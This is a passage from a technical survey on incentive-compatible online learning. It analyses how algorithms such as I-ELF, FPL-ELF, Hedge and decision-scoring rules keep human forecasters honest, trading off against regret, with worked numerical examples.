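A learner can use I-ELF by holding a new competition before each round, based on all the events so far, and following the winner's advice. Experts maximise their chance of winning each competition by being honest, so honesty is optimal for every forward-looking expert.

But if a learner uses I-ELF unchanged, its regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose one of two experts always reports 1 and the other always reports 0. In every round one has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, so the accurate one always wins the lottery. The learner therefore follows whichever expert has been right more often. If the outcomes alternate, the experts are tied before every odd round, and before every even round the leader is about to be wrong. The learner loses 750 in 1,000 rounds on average, while each expert loses 500.

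Freeman and colleagues fixed this with a variant called ELF-X, which includes expert i's own loss in the average. The accurate expert in this example then wins each lottery with probability 0.75 instead of 1. They showed that ELF-X is truthful for forward-looking experts but could not prove that it is no-regret.

Freeman and colleagues also tested ELF-X on the football forecasts they had used to test WSU. Its average regret seemed to fall over the season, most clearly with five forecasters, but it did worse than WSU on the same reports, especially in large groups. In the longer simulation, ELF-X briefly did better than the others after the best group of experts changed, probably because it had been slower to settle on the first group. Freeman and colleagues concluded that WSU is probably the better choice in practice, even for forward-looking experts, because experts gained so little by lying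 in their examples.

### FPL-ELF: penalties instead of prizes

Komiyama and colleagues found the first algorithm with a proof of both properties in 2025. Their algorithm, FPL-ELF, replaces the prizes in the lotteries with penalty points. Before each round, the learner does the following for every past round:

1. It draws one expert at random as the candidate, each with probability 1/K.
2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ℓ, where ℓ is the candidate's loss in that past round. No one else can get a point.

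The learner then follows the expert with the fewest points, using a little random noise to break ties. It redraws all the old lotteries every round. If it kept the old draws and an expert could see them, the expert might know that the next lottery could not change the leader. Honesty would then be no better for that expert than any other report.

FPL-ELF is a form of follow the perturbed leader, a method that goes back to Hannan in 1957. The method adds random noise to each expert's total loss and follows the expert with the lowest result. An adversary can exploit a learner that always follows the current leader, and the noise prevents this. In FPL-ELF, let W be 1 if an expert gets a point for a given round and 0 otherwise. Since W is 1 with probability (½ + ¼ℓ)/K, 4K·W − 2 is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the expert's loss ℓ. Over many rounds the errors add up to a random walk, which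 acts as the noise, and the expert with the fewest points has the lowest estimated total loss.

The estimates are noisy. With two experts whose losses average about 0.2, the estimated difference between their totals after 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 590. An expert whose true total is better by 100 has the better estimated total about 57 per cent of the time. With a lead of 1,000, this rises to about 95 per cent.

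If T is at least K, the regret of FPL-ELF is of order √(TK) · log T. The proof assumes that the outcomes and beliefs were fixed in advance. The chance of selecting each expert in a given round is then the same whether the learner redraws the old lotteries or keeps them, so the proof can study the simpler version that keeps them. It counts how often the leader changes:

- Each change of leader adds at most 4K to the regret bound, because 4K is the difference between the highest and lowest possible estimates for one round.
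- The leader can lose its place only if it is the candidate, which has probability 1/K, and only if some other expert is within one point of it.
- The factors of K cancel, so the cost of these changes is at most four times the expected number of close rounds. Round t is close with probability of order √(K/t), up to logarithms, and these probabilities add up to order √(TK).

The random walk itself adds another term of order √(TK ln K).

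This argument explains why the algorithm uses penalties. If the lotteries gave out prizes instead, the leader would be sure to keep its place only when it won one.

The guarantee is much weaker than WSU's. For three experts and 10,000 rounds, the random-walk term alone is around 3,000, while WSU's whole bound is about 210. The guarantee also worsens faster as the number of experts grows. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, √(TK) is 1,000 and √(T ln K) is about 215, before constants and the extra logarithm.

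The factor of √K arises because FPL-ELF uses only one expert's loss from each past round, although the learner knows all of them. Holding a separate penalty draw for every expert would use all the losses, but Komiyama and colleagues proved that this version is not truthful. An expert's chance of being selected would then depend on the product of its own loss and a rival's, and both losses depend on the same outcome. In their example, an expert believes an event has probability ½ and is sure the rival will report 1. The expert does best to report less than ½, which makes it less likely that both do badly at once. Drawing a single candidate removes the product, because only one expert's loss can then affect the points.

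Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that every truthful algorithm of this kind has belief regret of at least order √(TK), even when the learner observes every report. They could not prove it, and the question appears to be open.

### Paying for only one or two reports

When the learner hears only one expert per round, Komiyama and colleagues separate exploration from exploitation, as truthful advertising auctions do. In each round, the learner picks an expert at random with probability ε and records the loss. Otherwise, it runs the penalty lotteries on the recorded losses and follows the winner, but learns nothing from that expert's forecast.

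Exploration adds at most εT to the regret. Using fewer observations makes the estimates noisier, which adds about √(TK/ε). Setting ε = (K/T)^(1/3) balances the two terms and gives regret of order T^(2/3) K^(1/3) log T. With three experts and 10,000 rounds, the learner explores in about 670 of them.

| What the learner hears | Honest experts | Truthful for myopic experts | Truthful for forward-looking experts |
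|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | √(T ln K) | √(T ln K) | √(TK) log T |
| Only the selected expert's report | √(TK) | √(TK) + K ln T | T^(2/3) K^(1/3) log T |

A second report per round would remove most of the difference. The learner can follow the current leader while also paying one randomly chosen expert for a forecast and using that expert as the round's candidate. It keeps the choice of candidate but redraws the penalties. The algorithm is still truthful, and its regret is again of order √(TK) log T. For an agency that pays a fixed fee per forecast, this doubles the cost of each event.

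### What experts may believe about each other

The truthfulness of I-ELF, and of the algorithms built on it, depends on belief independence, which means that each expert regards the outcome and the other experts' reports in one round as independent of those in every other round. Within a round, an expert may hold any beliefs, such as that a rival already knows the outcome.

Much of the earlier research used a weaker form of truthfulness, which requires honesty to be optimal only when the other experts' reports are fixed numbers. Witkowski and colleagues call this incentive compatibility for immutable beliefs, because it suits experts who would not change their minds on learning the others' reports. That assumption makes more sense for people who bet because they disagree than for forecasters who each have part of the evidence, since these forecasters' reports tend to be higher when the event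 is going to happen.

A mechanism may be truthful in the weaker sense and still reward lying. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with four forecasters, where two forecasters' reports set the stakes for the other two, and higher reports raise the stakes. One forecaster has better information than the rest and believes the event has probability 0.8. The stakes average 0.6 if the event happens, because the others will probably have reported high numbers, and 0.448 if it doesn't, so the forecaster does best to report 0.843. WSU and I-ELF avoid this problem within a round because they add the rivals' losses to an expert's payoff and never multiply the expert's own loss by them.

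Multiplication is harder to avoid between rounds. Komiyama and colleagues describe an expert with a rival who, after doing badly in the first round, will do badly in every later one, but who will otherwise be too good to beat. The expert's first report therefore matters only if the rival does badly, so the expert should choose it as if the rival were certain to do badly.

An expert's best report can be far from its true belief. Suppose two experts compete over 101 events under I-ELF with the quadratic loss, and expert 1 believes that the first event has probability 0.6. Expert 1 also believes that this event will show whether expert 2's model works. If the event happens, expert 2 will forecast the other 100 perfectly. If it doesn't, expert 2 will report 0.5 on all of them, as expert 1 does. The first lottery decides the competition only if the experts split the other 100 lotteries evenly,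 which has a probability of about 0.3 per cent if the event happens and 8 per cent if it doesn't. Expert 1's best report on the first event is therefore about 0.06.

Belief independence is therefore a demanding assumption. A learner tracks experts' records because past accuracy tends to predict future accuracy. An expert violates the assumption if it believes this about its rivals and is unsure how good they are. It can hold if the expert has a settled view of each rival's skill, whether high or low. The assumption isn't needed for WSU with myopic experts, because they care about only one round.

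### Correlated events

Events are often correlated. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* that swing states tend to swing together in an election, and that an early upset in a tournament changes the odds of later games.

If events are correlated enough, no competition can reliably find the best forecaster, even if everyone is honest. Suppose all the events are copies of one another, and one forecaster reports 0.4 on each while another reports 0.6. One of these is the true probability, but the outcomes are either all 0 or all 1, so a thousand events provide no more information than one. Any selection rule has at most a 60 per cent chance of picking the right forecaster in the worse of the two cases, a true probability of 0.4 or one of 0.6.

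Less extreme correlation can cause similar problems. In another example, a single coin toss determines whether every event has probability ¼ or every event has probability ¾, and the outcomes are then independent. Before the toss, the correct forecast for each event is ½. Yet over a long competition, a forecaster who reports ½ will almost certainly do worse than someone who always reports ¼ or someone who always reports ¾, depending on the toss.

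Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues therefore limit the correlation. Each event may depend in any way on the other events in its block, which contains at most B events. The outcomes of all events outside the block must together change the event's probability by less than c. In a country's local elections, a block could be all the races in one state, and c would limit the effect of the national mood.

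Under this condition, they study Hedge, which they call multiplicative weights, as a way of choosing a winner after all the events. Hedge is only approximately truthful, meaning that sensible reports stay close to beliefs. With a step size η below 1/(4B), any report that differs from the expert's belief by more than 4Bη + c is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. Larger blocks therefore require a smaller step size, but no step size removes the error c. In the coin-toss example, c is ¼ unless the block includes nearly every event, so the guarantee is almost useless.

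The number of events needed to find a nearly optimal forecaster grows with B². The constants are also large, so the theorem requires about 390,000 events when B = 1, and 39 million when B = 10, for a 95 per cent chance of choosing one of 100 forecasters whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. The bound may be loose. If 1,000 events come in separate blocks of ten identical copies, they contain as much information as 100 independent events, which suggests that the number needed should grow with B instead of B².

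The theorem also assumes immutable beliefs, so it allows the outcomes to be correlated but treats the rivals' reports as fixed. It doesn't cover an expert who expects the first few rounds to reveal how good a rival is. Witkowski and colleagues suggest that I-ELF may remain approximately truthful when correlation is mild, but nobody has proved this.

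## Approximate truthfulness from stability and differential privacy

FPL-ELF makes honesty exactly optimal for forward-looking experts, but its regret bound grows with √K, while Hedge's grows with √(ln K). A learner that accepts slightly dishonest reports can avoid the √K growth by running Hedge with a step size so small that no single report changes the experts' shares by much.

In this research, "approximately truthful" can mean either that experts gain little by lying, however large the lie, or that an expert's best report is always close to their belief. Bounding belief regret requires reports close to beliefs, so a small gain from lying is not enough by itself.

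### Differential privacy and the gain from lying

Differential privacy comes from research on data protection. A randomised algorithm that takes one input from each person is ε-differentially private if changing one person's input never multiplies the probability of any event by more than e^ε. When ε is small, the output reveals little about anyone's data. McSherry and Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that the same property limits the incentive to lie.

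Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, gives a one-line proof. Let u be the value a person gets from the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every output is at least e^(−ε) times as likely after an honest input as after a lie, so

E[u after honesty] ≥ e^(−ε) · E[u after a lie] ≥ (1 − ε) · E[u after a lie] ≥ E[u after a lie] − ε

A person can therefore gain at most ε by lying. The proof uses only the range of u, so the bound holds whatever the person wants. If k people collude by changing their inputs together, the bound becomes kε.

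McSherry and Talwar also introduced a general way to build private algorithms, the exponential mechanism. The designer gives each possible output a score that depends on everyone's inputs. If one person can change any score by at most Δ, the mechanism picks each output with probability proportional to

exp(ε · score / 2Δ)

One person can change the numerator by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) and the normalizing sum in the denominator by at most the same factor, so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

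Hedge has this form. It selects expert i with probability proportional to exp(−η · total loss), so the outputs are the experts and the score is minus the total loss. One report changes an expert's total loss by at most 1, so Δ = 1 and ε = 2η. For a single report, ε = η is enough, because the report changes only its author's raw weight, and any rise in that weight also raises the sum of the weights.

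With three experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.015. If the learner pays $1,000 to the expert it selects, an expert can gain at most about $15 from the next event by lying about this one. The actual gain is usually far smaller. For example, when one of three equally weighted experts believes the event has probability 0.5 and the others report 0, the best lie raises that expert's chance of selection by only about five billionths.

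The bound is loose partly because it also covers other motives. Suppose one of three equally weighted experts secretly works for a rival, and all three could forecast perfectly. A completely wrong forecast raises the rival's share only from 0.333 to 0.335, but after 100 wrong forecasts in a row, the share is 0.45. For an expert who lies in all 10,000 rounds, the factor is e^150, which is too large to provide any useful limit.

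### Why a small gain is not enough

Roth raises the objection that if no input can change the output much, every report is approximately optimal, so people have no particular reason to choose the honest one. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) make the same point in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. They add that McSherry and Talwar's analysis does not show how to choose ε, where a smaller value weakens the incentive to lie but also makes the output less accurate. They also note that a lie can be at least slightly better than the truth whatever everyone else does.

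A pricing example shows how much harm these small gains can do. A seller offers software to 1,000 buyers, each willing to pay up to $2.10, and will charge everyone either $1 or $2. It asks buyers which prices they would accept, then chooses a price using the exponential mechanism, with expected revenue as the score and ε = 0.04. Buyers can buy at the chosen price regardless of their answers. If they are honest, the seller almost certainly charges $2 and earns $2,000. But each buyer can make the $1 price slightly more likely by claiming not to accept $2, and loses nothing by doing so. The expected gain is at most half a cent per buyer. If everyone lies this way, the seller almost certainly charges $1 and earns $1,000.

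A designer can also make the gain from lying small without making anyone more honest. Frongillo and colleagues note that mixing the selection rule with a random choice does this. In their contest between Alice, Bob and Charlie, Alice believes the probability is 0.5 but can win only by reporting 0 or 1. If the organiser picks the winner at random 99 per cent of the time and uses the scores otherwise, lying raises Alice's chance of winning by only 0.005, but her best report is still 0 or 1.

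### Penalties that restore honesty

Nissim and colleagues randomize between two mechanisms. The designer usually uses the exponential mechanism, but with a small probability q uses a commitment mechanism, which picks an option at random and makes people act as if their reports were true. Nobody can influence the random option, so under the commitment mechanism a lie can only hurt the person who tells it. If this expected penalty is larger than the possible gain from lying under the exponential mechanism, honesty is strictly best.

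In the pricing example, let q be 0.1. One time in ten, the seller picks $1 or $2 with equal probability and sells only to buyers who said they would accept that price. If the price is $2, a buyer who falsely rejected it misses a purchase that would have left them 10 cents better off. The expected loss from these cases is 0.5 cents. The expected gain from lying in the other nine cases out of ten is at most 0.45 cents, so lying no longer benefits the buyer. The seller earns about $1,950 on average.

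The requirement that honesty be strictly best also determines ε. As the population n grows, each person's influence shrinks, so the designer can reduce both ε and q. Nissim and colleagues show that the expected shortfall from the best option is then at most of order √(ln n / n).

*Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) extends this lottery to many rounds, in which a planner learns which of several rules works best while the same people keep returning. For example, if a seller sets prices from past bids, buyers may bid low early to bring later prices down. In each round, the planner uses either the rule that Hedge recommends or a commitment mechanism that penalises lies.

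The usual definition of privacy for online algorithms limits how much one input can change the whole sequence of outputs. Huh and Kandasamy need only a weaker condition, that each round's choice, taken separately, is differentially private. Hedge meets this weaker condition without any change, though it does not meet the usual definition.

The proof works backwards from the last round, where there are no later rounds for a lie to influence and the penalty makes honesty best. In the round before, people know they will be honest later, so they need to consider only what a single lie would gain. The planner therefore never has to deter a plan to lie in many rounds, against which the privacy bound is useless.

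If people care about the next T^h rounds, with h between 0 and 1, the regret is of order T^((1+h)/2). A rough calculation explains the rate. A lie gains about η · T^h, so the probability of the penalty has to be of the same order. Over all T rounds, the penalty then adds about η · T^(1+h) to the regret, and Hedge's slow start adds about 1/η. Choosing η to balance these two terms gives the exponent. Over 10,000 rounds, people who look 100 rounds ahead have h = ½, which raises the order of regret from 100 to 1,000.

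In Huh and Kandasamy's result, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, so it is optimal for each person if everyone else is honest. This is weaker than WSU's guarantee that honesty is optimal whatever the others report.

The lottery does not carry over directly to experts who report probabilities, because it requires a minimum penalty for every lie. An expert who reports 0.699 instead of their true belief of 0.7 adds only a millionth to their expected quadratic loss. Restricting reports to a few fixed values could provide such a minimum if the experts' beliefs were also limited to those values.

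### How Hedge keeps lies small

Frongillo and colleagues proved that experts who want weight do better to avoid large lies. They call a report dominated if some other report gives the expert a better chance of selection whatever the rivals report. Under Hedge with the quadratic loss and η below ¼, every report more than 4η from the expert's belief is dominated. Reports therefore stay within 4η of beliefs as long as experts avoid dominated reports, even if they don't find the best one.

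The theorem covers a wider family of algorithms called follow the regularised leader. These choose the shares π that maximise

η · Σᵢ πᵢ · (total score of expert i) − F(π)

where an expert's score in a round is one minus the quadratic loss. Without the regulariser F, the learner would give all the weight to the leader, and one report could change everything. F penalises concentrated shares, so the learner spreads the weight more evenly and reacts less to each report. Hedge results when F is Σᵢ πᵢ ln πᵢ.

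The proof depends on how much share an expert gets for a small increase in their total score. Call this rate v, leaving out the factor η. Under Hedge, v is π(1 − π). It must meet two conditions:

- As the expert's own score rises, v must change gradually. Under Hedge, its slope is v(1 − 2π), which is never larger in size than v. For η below ½, this makes the expected share a concave function of the report, with a single peak.
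- One round must not change v by much. Frongillo and colleagues show that under Hedge, the value v₁ if the event happens and the value v₀ if it doesn't differ by a factor of at most e^(3η).

At the peak, the report satisfies the same equation that described the best lie under multiplicative weights:

p/(1 − p) = b · v₁ / [(1 − b) · v₀]

Because v₁ and v₀ are nearly equal, the odds p/(1 − p) differ from the odds of the belief by a factor of at most e^(3η). Changing the log-odds by x changes the probability by at most x/4, so the best report is within 3η/4 of the belief. The published bound of 4η comes from a looser approximation in the last step.

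This argument treats everything outside the current round as known, including future outcomes. An expert doesn't know those outcomes, but in every possible future the expected share falls as the report rises beyond b + 4η. The average over all futures therefore falls too, as does any sum of later shares with nonnegative weights. The result thus applies to forward-looking experts, as long as they believe that the events are independent and treat their rivals' reports as fixed. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that it also holds when rivals react to earlier reports.

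Low belief regret follows directly. Changing a report by 4η changes its quadratic loss by at most 8η, so the best expert's reports lose at most 8ηT more than their beliefs would. Adding a standard bound on regret against the reports gives

belief regret ≤ 10ηT + (ln K)/η

With η = √(ln K / (10T)), the bound is 2√(10T ln K). For three experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 663, and every undominated report is within 0.013 of the expert's belief. The random-walk term alone in FPL-ELF's bound is around 3,000. Using the 3η/4 limit and the tighter standard bound for Hedge would reduce the bound from 663 to about 296, compared with 148 when experts are honest.

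The second condition rules out some common regularisers. With F = ½ Σᵢ πᵢ², an expert who is far enough behind has a share of exactly zero, and a slightly better score leaves it at zero. If only one outcome could bring the share back above zero, the expert does best to report probability 1 for that outcome. Frongillo and colleagues suspect that F has to resemble the regulariser used in Hedge.

Small lies may still do harm that regret doesn't measure. Experts may spend time modelling their rivals and working out the best lie instead of improving their forecasts. Frongillo and colleagues suggest a smaller step size to make this less worthwhile, though it slows learning. Komiyama and colleagues cite the same concern as a reason to want exact truthfulness.

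### How many events a competition needs

Frongillo and colleagues also used Hedge to choose the winner of a forecasting competition. The organiser wants a forecaster whose average squared error, measured against the events' true probabilities, is within g of the best forecaster's. The table shows how many events are enough to find such a forecaster with 95 per cent probability when there are 100 forecasters and g is 0.1.

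| Rule | Incentives | Order of growth | Enough events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Exaggeration can pay, so the count assumes honesty | (ln K)/g² | 1,500 |
| I-ELF | Exactly truthful for independent events | (K ln K)/g² | 1.5 million |
| Hedge | Lies of more than 0.01 are dominated | (ln K)/g² | 166,000 |

No rule can improve on the order (ln K)/g², even with honest forecasters. If one forecaster always says 1 and another always says 0, finding the better one means finding out which side of a nearly fair coin is more likely, which takes about 1/g² tosses.

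The figure for I-ELF is already an improvement. The original analysis by Witkowski and colleagues had K² in place of K and would require about 18 million events. Frongillo and colleagues removed a factor of K by noticing that each forecaster rarely wins a lottery, so their number of wins varies less than the older proof assumed. (Their theorem gives a smaller constant than its proof supports, and the table uses the one from the proof.)

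The remaining factor of K comes from the lotteries. Suppose one forecaster is always right and 99 are always wrong. Their scores on a single event would identify the good one. Under I-ELF, the perfect forecaster wins each lottery with probability 0.02, and each of the others wins with probability just under 0.01. After 115 events, the perfect forecaster has four or more wins about 20 per cent of the time, but there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the others does. Frongillo and colleagues prove that this problem affects every truthful rule that gives out one point per event, treats forecasters alike, and never lets one forecaster's better report help another.

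Hedge matches the best possible order, but its constant is too large for most real contests. The Kaggle basketball competition whose winner admitted to skewing predictions had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. With honest forecasters, about 1,800 events would have been enough for the same accuracy. The theorem for Hedge requires about 196,000, and the tighter 3η/4 limit would only reduce this to about 37,000. It is not known whether an exactly truthful rule can achieve the order (ln K)/g².

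### Choosing several experts at once

Many competitions reward more than one forecaster. Kaggle's 2023 basketball contest, for example, paid the top eight. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* therefore studies a learner that selects m of the K experts in each round. The learner could run WSU with every possible group as a single expert, but 100 experts form about 75 million groups of five.

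The paper's main algorithm is a version of follow the perturbed leader that selects the m experts with the lowest total losses after adding noise. With Laplace noise of scale s, an expert's best report is at most 2/(s − 2) from its belief. If the learner wants a low average loss across the group, setting s = √(T / ln(K/m)) for K experts and T rounds gives belief regret of order √(T ln(K/m)). With 100 experts, groups of five and 10,000 rounds, s is about 58, and an expert's best report is within 0.036 of its belief.

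The shape of the noise matters because an expert who is far behind needs a favorable draw to be selected. Under Laplace noise, reducing the expert's total loss by one point makes that draw more likely by a factor of at most e^(1/s), however far behind the expert is. Under Gaussian noise, this factor grows as the expert falls further behind, so an expert who is far behind can care much more about one outcome than the other and therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

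The learner can instead run m copies of WSU, each of which adds one expert to the group. This method is exactly truthful for myopic experts, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of about √m. It also works when the learner needs only one good forecast from the group, so that a second good expert adds less than the first. The learner then competes with 63 to 100 per cent of the best group's performance, depending on how much the experts duplicate each other.

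The researchers compared the two algorithms on forecasts that participants in FiveThirtyEight's public competition made for 284 football games in the 2022–23 season, with groups of five chosen from 20 or 100 forecasters. The two algorithms had similar regret. To simulate lying under the noisy algorithm, the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, up to the theoretical limit. Over such a short season, that limit is 0.16 for 20 forecasters and 0.26 for 100, so the guarantee allows large lies. Random errors also simulate strategic lying poorly, because they partly cancel out over a season, while experts who exaggerate all err in the direction that suits them.

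The paper also states that the noisy algorithm is approximately truthful under bandit feedback, with regret of order √(KT ln(K/m)). This conflicts with Komiyama and colleagues' later claim to the first no-regret result for forward-looking experts in that setting, even among approximately truthful algorithms. The proof that lies stay small requires that one report change a total loss by at most 1. Under bandit feedback, importance weighting lets one report from a rarely selected expert change the estimated total by 100 or more, so the limit on lies does not carry over without a further argument.

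## Experts who care about the decision, not their record

The guarantees for WSU, FPL-ELF and Hedge assume that experts care only about their weight. But an expert may also care what the learner does with a forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a hiring committee member who misstates the odds that a candidate will accept another job, to steer the committee's offers towards a favourite. Similarly, a company division may misreport demand for a product to attract research money. A good record is useful to such experts mainly because it gives them more influence over later decisions.

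### Why a proper loss is not enough

Under a proper loss, a small lie adds very little to an expert's expected loss. With the quadratic loss, reporting d above one's belief adds only d² but moves the learner's prediction in proportion to d. When d is small, d² is much smaller, so an expert who benefits from a higher prediction always gains by exaggerating a little.

The best lie under WSU is easy to calculate when the learner predicts the weighted average of the reports. This is a new calculation, not a published result. Suppose an expert with share π gains v for each unit by which the prediction rises, and values share in the next round at ω per unit. Reporting d above their belief raises the prediction by πd and lowers their expected next share by ηπ(1 − π)d². The net gain is

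vπd − ωηπ(1 − π)d²

which is largest at

d = v / [2ωη(1 − π)]

If belief plus d exceeds 1, the expert reports 1.

If an expert has a belief of 0.5, a share of 0.1 and v = ω = 1, and the step size is 0.05, the formula gives a bias of about 11, so the expert reports 1. This lie raises the prediction by 0.05 and lowers the expert's expected share by only about 0.001. If ω is 200 instead, the best report is about 0.556, a bias of 0.056.

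The expert's share has little effect on the bias unless the share is large. An expert with a small share can't move the prediction much, but also has little to lose. An expert with most of the weight has few rivals to lose it to, so the bias rises to 0.5 with a share of 0.9 and ω = 200.

The step size matters much more. To have low regret over a long run, WSU needs a small η, which also reduces the weight an expert can expect to lose by lying. The table shows the bias of one of ten equally weighted experts when η = √(ln K / T) and v = 1.

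| Rounds | Step size | Bias if ω = 200 | ω needed to keep the bias at 0.056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 920 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.18 | 660 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | Reports 1 | 6,600 |

Ordinary regret may not reveal the problem. If all ten experts want a higher prediction and ω is 1, they all report 1. Regret is then zero, and only belief regret can show the damage.

### Saving influence for later

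The value of share, ω, depends on how many chances remain to use it. In the last round, share has no future value, so an expert who wants a higher prediction reports 1 regardless of the step size.

A further new calculation shows how the bias develops before then. Suppose an expert with a small share wants a higher prediction in every round, and would be about as accurate as the average if honest. Let a be the total amount by which one unit of share can raise the predictions in the remaining rounds. With one more round to go, the expert chooses d to maximise

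d + a(1 − ηd²)

The best choice is d = 1/(2ηa), which raises a by 1/(4ηa). This means that a² grows by about 1/(2η) for each extra round. With n rounds left, a is therefore about √(n/(2η)), and the best bias is about

d = 1/√(2ηn)

In an example with 100 experts, 10,000 rounds and a step size of 0.021, one expert believes the probability is 0.5 in every round. The expert overstates it by about 0.05 at the start and 0.16 with 1,000 rounds left, then reports 1 in roughly the last 130 rounds. Over the whole run, this raises the predictions by a total of about 4.8. Reporting 1 from the beginning would raise them by only 0.9, because the expert would soon have almost no share left.

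Looking ahead therefore makes this expert more honest, though under WSU it gives an expert who wants only weight a small reason to lie. If η shrinks like 1/√T, the bias at the start shrinks like T^(−1/4). But looking ahead has this effect only if the expert cares about many future predictions, since someone who cares about a single decision has no reason to save influence for later.

The ordinary regret bound still offers some protection because it holds whatever the experts want. If one of ten experts is always honest, WSU's total loss over 10,000 rounds is at most about 303 more than that expert's, however the other nine behave. This guarantee is of little use if everyone with good information has the same stake in the decision, or if most of the harm comes from one important decision. Privacy-based bounds also apply whatever an expert wants, but they limit only how much an expert can gain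 by lying, not how large the lie can be.

### Paying experts to give up their interest

Boutilier gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in a park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so may benefit if the mayor rents it. If the learner knows how much an expert gains from each decision, it can deduct that gain from the expert's pay.

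Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast is at least 40 per cent, and the forecaster gets a $4 kickback if she does. The mayor pays the forecaster $100 times one minus the quadratic loss. If the forecaster believes the chance is 30 per cent, an honest report earns $79 on average. A report of 40 per cent earns $78 on average plus the kickback, for a total of $82. Any forecaster whose belief is between 20 and 40 per cent does best by reporting 40.

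The mayor can fix this by deducting $4 from the fee whenever she rents the hall. The lie now pays $78 in total, and honesty is optimal again. Boutilier calls this a compensation rule and proves that every truthful payment must have the same form, a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know the 40 per cent threshold in advance, as long as the mayor promises to deduct from the fee whatever the forecaster gains from her decision.

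The payment must also be large enough that the forecaster takes part. If the mayor pays at most $1 instead of $100, and rents the hall when she gets no forecast, an honest forecaster who believes the chance is 30 per cent earns $0.79 but could get $4 by staying silent. To prevent this whatever her default decision is, the mayor has to make honesty worth at least as much to the forecaster as the forecaster's favourite decision. This could cost her as much as the forecaster's whole stake, so Boutilier recommends consulting experts who have little at stake, whose interests are similar to the decision maker's, or who can't refuse.

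The decision maker often knows the expert's stake only approximately. If the kickback is really $5 and the mayor deducts $4, forecasters with beliefs between 30 and 40 per cent still gain by reporting 40. If the decision maker knows each benefit to within a range of width δ and always deducts the midpoint, the expert gains at most δ by lying. Lying also does limited harm, because experts are most tempted to lie near the threshold, where the mayor is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall.

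WSU can't easily take such deductions from an expert's share rather than in money. In the earlier example with ω = 1, an expert who reports 1 instead of 0 raises the prediction by 0.1. Deducting that benefit would take away the expert's entire share of 0.1.

### When the decision determines what anyone can observe

The mayor's choice of where to hold the ceremony doesn't affect the weekend's weather. In many other cases, the decision does affect the outcome, and nobody learns what would have happened under a different decision. An expert may then have a reason to lie even without a personal interest in the decision.

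Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. It runs a decision market, in which experts forecast the result of each option and the company chooses the one with the better forecast. The market pays experts for improving the forecast for the chosen option and cancels trades on the other. Suppose the current forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a 40 per cent chance for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third.

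If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved on the market's forecast for wind. If the expert instead says that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar. The expert is then paid because their solar forecast has an expected quadratic loss 0.11 lower than the market's, but the company ends up with the worse investment. Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with first noticing this kind of problem.

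One solution is for the company to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of the option it chose. EXP3 uses the same importance weighting. Suppose the company picks the better-looking option 90 per cent of the time. An honest expert now has an expected score of 0.11, because the company chooses solar one time in ten and multiplies the score by ten. An expert who lies about wind also expects 0.11 from the solar forecast, but expects to lose 0.16 on the false wind forecast, so lying no longer raises the expert's expected score.

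Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can be strictly truthful only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen, so the company must be willing to choose an option it believes is wrong. In the example, this lowers its chance of a profit only from 40 to 39.3 per cent, but if the stakes were high enough, no company would build the wrong power plant to keep its forecasters honest. It could reduce the chance of making the wrong choice to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply some scores by a thousand. The scheme also assumes that experts have no interest of their own in solar or wind. If they do, the company has to deduct that benefit as well.

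*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other remedies, including scoring the expert on a related outcome that the decision can't affect. It also proposes scoring a recommendation by the value it would have had, whether or not the decision maker followed it. The mayor could do this because she learns whether it rained whatever she decides, but the energy company could not.

### Giving the expert a share of the result

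A decision maker who refuses to choose at random can still get an honest recommendation by tying the expert's pay to the outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends one action and predicts its outcome, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation.

An ordinary scoring rule works badly here because it rewards predictability. If one project has an even chance of success and another is certain to fail, an expert paid by the quadratic loss does best by recommending the second and predicting that it will fail. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives when the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

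The solution is to sell the expert shares in the project, at a price that rises with the number bought. In one simple scheme, an expert who predicts an average return of m receives m shares and pays m²/2 for them. If the true average is μ, the expert's expected profit is

mμ − m²/2

This is highest at m = μ, where it equals μ²/2. An honest prediction is therefore optimal, and a better project earns the expert more. If a profitable investment returns 1 and an unprofitable one returns 0, the expert in the example above earns 0.08 in expectation for recommending wind and 0.056 for recommending solar.

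Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some edge cases, every truthful rule in this setting amounts to giving or selling the expert shares. Such a rule can reward the expert for an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its average value, but not for any other information about the outcome. For example, rewarding an accurate forecast of the risk would give the expert a reason to recommend projects whose risk is easy to predict.

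With several experts, the same result generally rules out letting anyone bet against the project, because an expert who did so could profit by recommending a bad one. It also means an expert whose information turns out to be useless may still expect to gain, unlike a prediction market trader who agrees with the current price.

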